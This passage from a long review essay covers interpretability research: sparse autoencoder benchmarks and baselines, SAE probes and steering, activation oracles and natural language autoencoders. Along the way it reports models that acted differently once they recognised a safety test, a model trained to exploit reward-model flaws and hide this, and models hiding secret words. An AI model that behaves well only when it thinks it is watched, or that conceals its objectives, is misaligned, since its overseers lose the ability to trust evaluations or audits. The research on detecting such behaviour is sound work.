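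Their abstract says that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing here means predicting a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant latent. Editing means changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, show where the probing and editing figures come from:

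| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder produced the 0.69 for probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder produced the 0.73 for editing but did worse at probing. With JumpReLU SAEs, the frozen decoder and frozen encoder explained only 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE.

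The scores also need to be compared with what guessing or an ineffective edit would achieve. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen encoder kept about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen decoder kept about 87%. The editing score is the average of two parts, whether the chosen fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit with no effect would fail the first part and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, so its improvement over 0.5 was only a quarter of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, where the baselines came very close to the trained SAEs. But the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely better than an edit with no effect.

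### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the closest match overall, and it is not really random. A direction d with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point d₀ can be written as

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to d₀. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose u to lie almost exactly along a real feature, which gives the latent a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, about 30 times the typical value.

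Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This holds if the feature must fall inside the range, but a latent can be useful without aligning that closely. Their results suggest that small movements matter a good deal. When the directions were drawn uniformly at random and kept fixed, the BatchTopK SAE explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.562 for editing. When the directions could move by up to about 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95), it explained 69% and scored 0.681.

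The two decoder baselines are also flawed as random controls for interpretability and probing, because both scores depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in these baselines the encoder learns freely. This makes the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE's interpretability score of 0.88 less surprising. The frozen encoder is the fairer control, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

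Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen ones across models, layers and SAE types, using three seeds each. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is not evidence that the two versions are equal. It is therefore too strong to say that frozen SAEs match trained ones, but the gaps are often uncomfortably small for scores that are supposed to show whether an SAE has learned the right features. An SAE with random activation patterns also keeps more than half of the advantage in probing, which it should not. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

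### Auditing the scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much benchmark scores vary between runs. Chanin co-created SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing test. Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For probing with a single latent, two scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, so single runs of this test could not have distinguished the frozen decoder from the trained SAE. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, lowers the threshold to 0.004 and would allow a better comparison.

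Two other tests in the collection had worse problems. One measures how well removing certain latents corrects a deliberately biased probe, and the other measures whether removing latents damages the probe for one concept but not the probes for others. In some settings, both tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. Chanin also built an SAE with exactly the right features for the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, and the bias test ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

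Probing did better on the artificial data, where its scores rose and fell with the true quality of the SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.70 when a single latent had to detect a single feature. So probing scores carry some information about SAE quality, despite what the frozen baselines might suggest, but they are too coarse. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared four very similar SAEs trained on Gemma, the rankings from different tests were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

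### Verdict on the evaluation scores: settled, January 2025 to May 2026

High scores for interpretability, probing or editing do not by themselves show that latents reflect what a model learned. Sixteen months after Heap and colleagues raised this problem, people who build SAEs were raising it too. They included Chanin, who helped create the tests and now advises against two of them, and Korznikov and colleagues, who had previously designed an SAE. The conference abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* limits its conclusion to the metrics, and the full paper calls itself "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The remaining questions are mostly about practice. Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new SAE to train the three frozen baselines with it and report the gap from each one separately, and Heap and colleagues ask for random networks as a routine control.

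### Verdict on the latents: open since January 2025

Researchers still disagree about whether latents are the units in which a model works. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not necessarily the only one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope that better designs will recover the real features. The evidence so far supports an intermediate position for current SAEs. Some latents in trained models are active on many different words and have accurate labels, and Heap and colleagues did not see such latents in models with random weights. But the number of these latents in an SAE can't be determined from its average score.

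Researchers can still test latents individually. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines latents that appear to represent reasoning and tries to refute that interpretation by inserting typical cue words into other text and having a language model construct counterexamples. A latent that responded to the cue words alone would be another case of the illusion found in BERT, where a narrow set of examples made a neuron's meaning look simpler than it was.

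## Are sparse autoencoders more useful than simpler methods?

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so it is hard to prove whether an SAE has found them. In early 2025, several researchers instead tested whether SAEs do practical jobs better than simpler methods, which doesn't require such a list. If the job is to flag harmful requests, for example, the researchers already know which requests are harmful and can count each method's mistakes.

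Whether SAE latents match real features is a separate question from whether they are useful. A latent could match a real feature and still detect it no better than a probe, and a latent that only reflects the input text could still be useful. But SAEs take a lot of compute to train, and researchers had justified much of the work on them by the hope of large practical benefits. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

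### AxBench

The first large comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), appeared in January 2025. It tested SAEs and about a dozen other methods on detecting whether a text contains a concept and on steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that its answers include the concept.

They used two Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that the DeepMind team had trained. For each of four layers they drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 short examples written by language models, half of them containing the concept. The simplest of these methods, difference in means, computes

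w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The weighted sum h·w then detects the concept, and replacing h with h + αw steers towards it, where α sets the strength. An SAE uses the latent's encoder weights for detection and its decoder direction for steering.

A language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F). Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method gets no credit for forcing the Golden Gate Bridge into gibberish. The averages over the four layers were:

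| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
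| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

In AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, SAEs did worse than prompting at both detecting concepts in text and steering the model's output. They also did worse than a simple method that subtracts the model's average activations on text without a concept from its average on text with it. This was partly because the SAE latents were badly labelled. When the team ignored the labels and picked whichever latent best separated the training examples, the detection score (AUROC) rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But that method needs labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and it does about as well as a classifier that counts words without looking inside the model.

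Better detection did not lead to better steering for either SAEs or probes. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. This fits the older finding that a model may not use a direction even if a probe can detect a concept from it.

### Choosing better latents

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explained some of the SAEs' weak performance. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) investigated how much by distinguishing latents that track the input from latents that influence the output. They multiplied a latent's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it should favour most, then amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether those tokens became more likely. A latent active on the word "primary" failed this check, and at high strength it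 made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for "hair" passed, and at the right strength it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

After Arad and colleagues dropped the latents that failed, SAE steering scored two to three times as high as in *AxBench*, close to LoRA, but only part of the gain came from the filter. At layer 31 of the larger Gemma model, SAEs scored 0.140 in *AxBench*, while Arad and colleagues got 0.387 with no filter and 0.470 with the strictest one. The filter mattered more at layer 20, where it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers. Filtering also removes concepts. Even a much looser threshold discarded about 60% of the latents in their main sample, and the higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of the discarded concepts.

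A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given their own posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched each tag to latents that were active on posts carrying it, kept the 50 best matches, and found that SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several of the site's forums. The LoRA score came from a different and probably harder set of concepts, since prompting also did better on the new labels. Still, SAE steering now scored nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, so many latents do influence what their new labels describe. Jørgensen and Hansen presented this as a partial rebuttal and conceded that prompting was still better overall. They called steering with latents a form of "controlled damage", more useful for checking whether a label is right than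 for use in a product.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether more interpretable SAEs steer better, as they should if SAEs owe their value to being interpretable. Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the two scores put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 latents active at a time (0.54) and absent or slightly negative for those with 500 or more. When the researchers selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved by about half compared with Arad's filter, and the correlation with interpretability fell to around zero. These results suggest that raising average interpretability scores is a poor way to get better control. But the study compared whole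 SAEs, so within a single SAE, a clearly labelled latent might still steer better than an obscure one.

Later work has mostly tried to predict which latents will steer a model effectively. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is suboptimal. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the positions of nearby latents partly predict how strongly a latent needs to be steered, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value.

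### Probing with scarce, skewed or wrong data

Steering is a hard test for SAEs because they have to compete with prompting, which chat models are trained to respond to. Probing looked more promising. A probe on raw activations can use any of several thousand numbers, including some that match the label only by chance. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this error, especially when there are few training examples or many are mislabeled.

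In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes.

Someone who tries many SAEs and reports only the best will eventually find one that beats the baselines by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick one method per task, then scored that method on test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and again with SAE probes added, so the difference in test scores measures how much SAEs help. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did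 slightly worse on average than with the baselines alone.

SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement under harder conditions. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and, in a direct comparison with logistic regression, flipped up to half the labels. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent tracked the English wording more closely than the concept and wasn't active on the French phrase.

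In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni's team had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried the Anthropic method on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole text too, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. Elsewhere in the project too, they wrote, "initial conclusions favoring SAE interpretability were later overturned when proper baselines were considered."

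They also compared eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer types were better at reconstructing activations, but showed no statistically significant improvement in probing.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

The DeepMind team published its results in March. It had trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma model, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. A further test set contained requests from new sources, jailbreaks the probes had not seen, and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected a probe restricted to a few latents to perform better on this set than an unrestricted one.

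An ordinary linear probe outperformed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, with an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar kinds of request and over 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent did worse on both. Combining five or more latents nearly closed the gap on familiar requests but left a larger gap on new ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on real chat conversations. Training them further on chats improved their results, but not enough to match the linear probe.

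Some of the loss comes from information that SAEs leave out. The team trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test requests but by 0.048 on the new ones, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAE. A reconstruction that looks adequate on familiar data can therefore lack information that a probe needs on unfamiliar data.

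This result is limited evidence against SAEs because the baseline scored 0.999, which SAEs could match but had no room to beat. The early tests were also not fully independent of one another. Nanda and Rajamanoharan of DeepMind worked on both probing studies, and all the tests relied mainly on Gemma Scope, although Kantamneni's team repeated its core experiments with different SAEs on a Llama model. However, the researchers had built SAEs themselves and wanted them to work, and they went to some trouble to give them a fair chance.

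### What losing to a baseline implies

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed the interpretation in a discussion of the DeepMind post. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues had made a similar concession in their paper.

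Marks also distinguished two lessons that people draw when a simple baseline does well. One is that the task was easier than it seemed, so success on it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that interpretability as a whole is needed less often than its researchers had thought. Which lesson applies depends on the baseline. In one auditing exercise, teams looked for a hidden objective that Marks and other researchers had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning worked well. That baseline involves no interpretability, so its success counts against all interpretability methods equally. But if a linear probe finds the same flaw in a dataset as an SAE does, the credit mostly passes from one interpretability method to another. Marks thinks a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline if it is used only as a classifier, without anyone studying its direction.

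A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap between SAEs and linear probes would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs missed it. The team member also stressed that the team had changed its mind because of many results together, including failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models.

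Both points seem right. The gap is good evidence against using today's SAEs as detectors when labelled examples exist, but weaker evidence about tasks where they don't. Marks thought most of interpretability's value lay in such tasks, for instance distinguishing a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's beliefs when both give the same answers on all the available data. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

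### Finding what nobody was looking for

Researchers don't have to specify in advance what an SAE should find, so it may reveal something they had not thought to test, whereas a probe can find only what it was trained to find. In the DeepMind team's own experiment, SAE latents revealed that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in a bracket, and the team removed the differences. Otherwise, the linear probes would presumably have learned the formatting too, so the published comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed.

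Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and often the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. A latent for full stops led the researchers to notice that, in a collection of human and AI-written text, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

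In both cases the researchers later used logistic regression to find the same problem, but by then they knew what to look for. An ordinary classifier gives only one direction to inspect, while an SAE splits the evidence into parts that someone may already have labelled. On the sentences that the dataset had mislabelled, the single latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The SAE's advantage is real, but it lies more in making such problems easier to find than in finding ones that simpler methods can't.

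Anthropic has continued to use SAEs in this way. According to its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), its researchers typically start from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which latents were active. These latents may point to something more general, such as distress or an awareness of being tested, and the researchers can then use them to monitor other transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern only syntax.

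One proposed remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had one for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged SAE's latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it was correct 74% of the time with those latents and 95% with the ordinary SAE's. These comparisons are only between SAEs, so they don't show whether either adds much to having a language model read the transcript.

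SAEs now compete with newer tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that puts activations into sentences. Both Kantamneni and Marks worked on it. A simpler alternative is to study individual neurons. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are mostly inactive, can be described concisely and behave predictably. Cammarata, in a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study networks directly, without training a second model. If that holds up, it removes the main reason for having SAEs. But researchers will have to compare neuron descriptions with prompting and probes, as they did with SAEs. A largely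 favourable commentary by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to models whose designs are secret.

### Judging research by measurable tasks

In the March post, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. The team still considered SAEs worth keeping for exploratory work, but it no longer expected them to transform the field and thought researchers had somewhat over-invested in them.

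In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues turned this into a general programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and chose instead to work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, using measurable tasks to track its progress. A central rule of the programme is "method minimalism", which means first trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing a new method only if these fail.

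The main example in Nanda's 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's existing safety tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misbehaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. This kind of simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

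Critics of the programme argue that short-term usefulness is a bad guide to basic science. They say curiosity led researchers to many of the most important discoveries long before anyone knew what they were for, and that requiring results on the tasks of the day would have stopped them. The 2026 forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that the comparison is uneven because interpretability methods have drawbacks that prompting doesn't. The work that survives is therefore the work that beat the baseline, which may not have improved understanding the most.

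The objection is a good argument against using such tasks as the only measure. DeepMind's programme allows open-ended exploration, but with a time limit and a measurable task at the end to validate the result. The objection is less convincing as a defence of how SAE research had actually proceeded. That research already had a measure of progress, the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and two years of improvement on it had brought neither clearly better probes nor agreement about what the latents are. Even without immediate applications, basic science needs experiments that could show it to be wrong, such as tests on artificial data with known features.

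Anthropic stayed with the more ambitious agenda for longer, but announced a similar turn towards near-term safety work in December 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Verdict: narrowed, January 2025 to May 2026

Researchers initially hoped that SAEs would give them better control over models and better detectors than simpler methods could. The remaining claim is that SAEs help people form hypotheses about a model or a dataset when nobody knows what to look for. Marks and members of the DeepMind team had largely agreed on this by spring 2025, when they compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups that may not be the true ones. The dispute over steering took longer. It ended, to the extent that it has, in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs but accepted that prompting works better and that SAEs are not a cure-all. This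 was sixteen months after *AxBench* and about twenty months after the first of two narrower negative results from autumn 2024 that Kantamneni and colleagues cite.

Researchers have not yet settled whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery. A fair test would give several teams the same model with an unknown fault and the same amount of time, and let only some of them use SAEs. The auditing exercise came close to this, and a plain search through the training data did well in it, which is a reason not to assume that SAEs are best.

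## Tools that describe activations in words

With SAEs, the reader has to work out what a set of latents has in common. Newer tools do this with a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions are easy to read but hard to check, because a language model can write something plausible about almost any input.

The same problem arose with probes in 2019, when Hewitt and Liang used random labels to test whether an answer came from the activation or from the probe. A probe is trained from scratch, but a verbaliser is usually a copy of the model it reads, so it may be able to produce the answer without using the activation.

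### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two early methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training and prompts the copy to describe the activation. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) first trains the copy to answer questions about activations. Earlier papers had tested both methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses.

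As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3, the baseline averaged 64% accuracy, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A verbaliser could therefore pass these benchmarks without access to the target's internals.

They then wrote questions that only the target could answer, by fine-tuning it on biographies of invented people and asking the verbaliser about those people. When the biographies matched what the names suggested, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, a control similar to Hewitt and Liang's random labels, LIT was right 3% of the time, so it had mostly been guessing from the names. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero.

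In a final test, the researchers trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on invented facts. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 27% over six attributes, compared with 24% when the target was also trained on the facts. Some of this may be guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but training the target made no visible difference. The facts were also hard to read with a linear probe, which averaged only 25% when trained on the activations.

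### Activation oracles

Three months later, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a much broader set of about a million examples. Some asked about a model's hidden instructions and some were yes-or-no classifications. About 600,000 asked for the words just before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

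h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same size as h. The user can then ask any question in ordinary language.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets that never appeared in the prompt. One group of models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every baseline, including methods that only prompted the model. On a new version of the shuffled biographies, accuracy for open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it. The oracles had never seen those facts, so the improvement is evidence that they can read something from activations. Most answers were still wrong, and the oracles gave them anyway because they had not been trained to express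 uncertainty.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the released oracles on tasks closer to safety work. They worried about text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the nearby words from the activations and answers from those. They collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary number. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification in both situations. This test assumes that the activations at those words encode whether a number is missing, which a probe on the same activations could confirm.

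They also asked the oracle about topics that Chinese models censor. It sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, because it had learned the facts itself and its training had loosened the censorship. But the oracle sometimes did more than recover text. When they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing.

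*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributed some of the poor results to scoring. Its co-authors included Karvonen and Nanda, one from each side of the dispute. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for sycophancy (a model adapting its answer to please the user), an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability when that was the correct answer, for an AUC of 0.83. Scoring does not explain all the failures, since Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test.

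Disagreement between an oracle's repeated answers is a useful warning sign. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only about a fifth of the questions. They accept that oracles still make things up frequently, and that reading a model's written reasoning often gives the same insight.

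### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. Unlike an oracle, it can be trained without questions that have known answers. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. They first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can recover h. The score is explained variance, as for SAEs, and it rose from 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

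A description can be false even when the reconstruction error is low. Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) for Korean history and (0, 1) for music. If the verbaliser writes "music" for the first and "Korean history" for the second, and the reconstructor has learned the swap, the error is zero but both descriptions are false. The verbaliser can also add false details, such as a king the input text never mentions, without raising the error if the reconstructor responds only to the topic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes this as the difference between identifying an activation and describing it.

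Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires readable text, or even text related to the activation. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information is probably not in the wording or the order. But this test would miss the swap in the example, because the French translation would still mention music.

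The verbalisers made false claims about the input text at a "substantial" rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

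Dingeto (2026) studied both problems in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. On a released NLA for a Qwen model, Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time and found that the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The other claims could still be true, and the test is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, a high reconstruction score is poor evidence that any one detail is correct.

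Dingeto tested for hidden codes in small artificial settings where the true descriptions were known. All five ordinary training runs developed codes, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, most of these false claims stopped helping reconstruction, while true claims still helped. This makes the substitution a stronger test than paraphrasing. Dingeto found the codes in the artificial settings, not in the released NLA.

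A description that only repeated the input would also score well. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens.

### What the descriptions add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how informative the descriptions were with five tests whose answers they knew, such as whether a description revealed a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. They noted that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions became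 more informative during training, but not that they reveal more than reading the text would.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on an auditing benchmark with proper baselines. The benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide this. This model had the same kind of hidden objective as the one in the auditing exercise where searching the training data worked well. An automated auditor won if it found the motive behind the model's odd habits. The paper reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

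NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data. But when auditors could search only the pretraining documents, which described the flaws, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned the model's individual habits but not the motive.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) published a harder test in August, in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected examples of surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a small computer function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. They turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about whether an edit would change Gemma's behaviour, and asked Claude Opus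 4.8 to judge them.

Opus did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the transcript alone. In the settings tested, the tools changed its AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the NLA's output explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had an effect.

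Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do well in auditing games because a secret implanted by fine-tuning appears nowhere in the prompt and so stands out, whereas the cause of everyday behaviour is usually in the prompt already. Their test is also limited, since some of its results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author of the 2025 critique of SAE probes, was also a lead author of the NLA paper and a co-author of this test. So was Samuel Marks, who supervised the test. This time the tool's own developers applied the lesson about baselines, publishing an unfavourable comparison three months after releasing the tool.

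Bazzani and Mossing reported a more favourable comparison in November. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B either a document or an NLA's descriptions of a few activations from that document, then asked for the author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document for nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question.

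This is the best evidence so far that an NLA can bring out information that a model has but does not report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the result does not show that the information was missing from the text. The NLA also started by imitating descriptions from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have learned to describe texts better than Qwen does. Training another copy of Qwen to write such descriptions from the text would test this.

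Every score in the same study rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but adding the reward only for a short final phase made them more accurate with little extra vagueness.

Activation differences offer another way to rule out text inversion. If researchers run a fine-tuned model and the original model on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other, much of the prompt's contribution should cancel out. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to such differences and recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

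### How Anthropic checked the Opus 4.6 findings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked the main findings in other ways.

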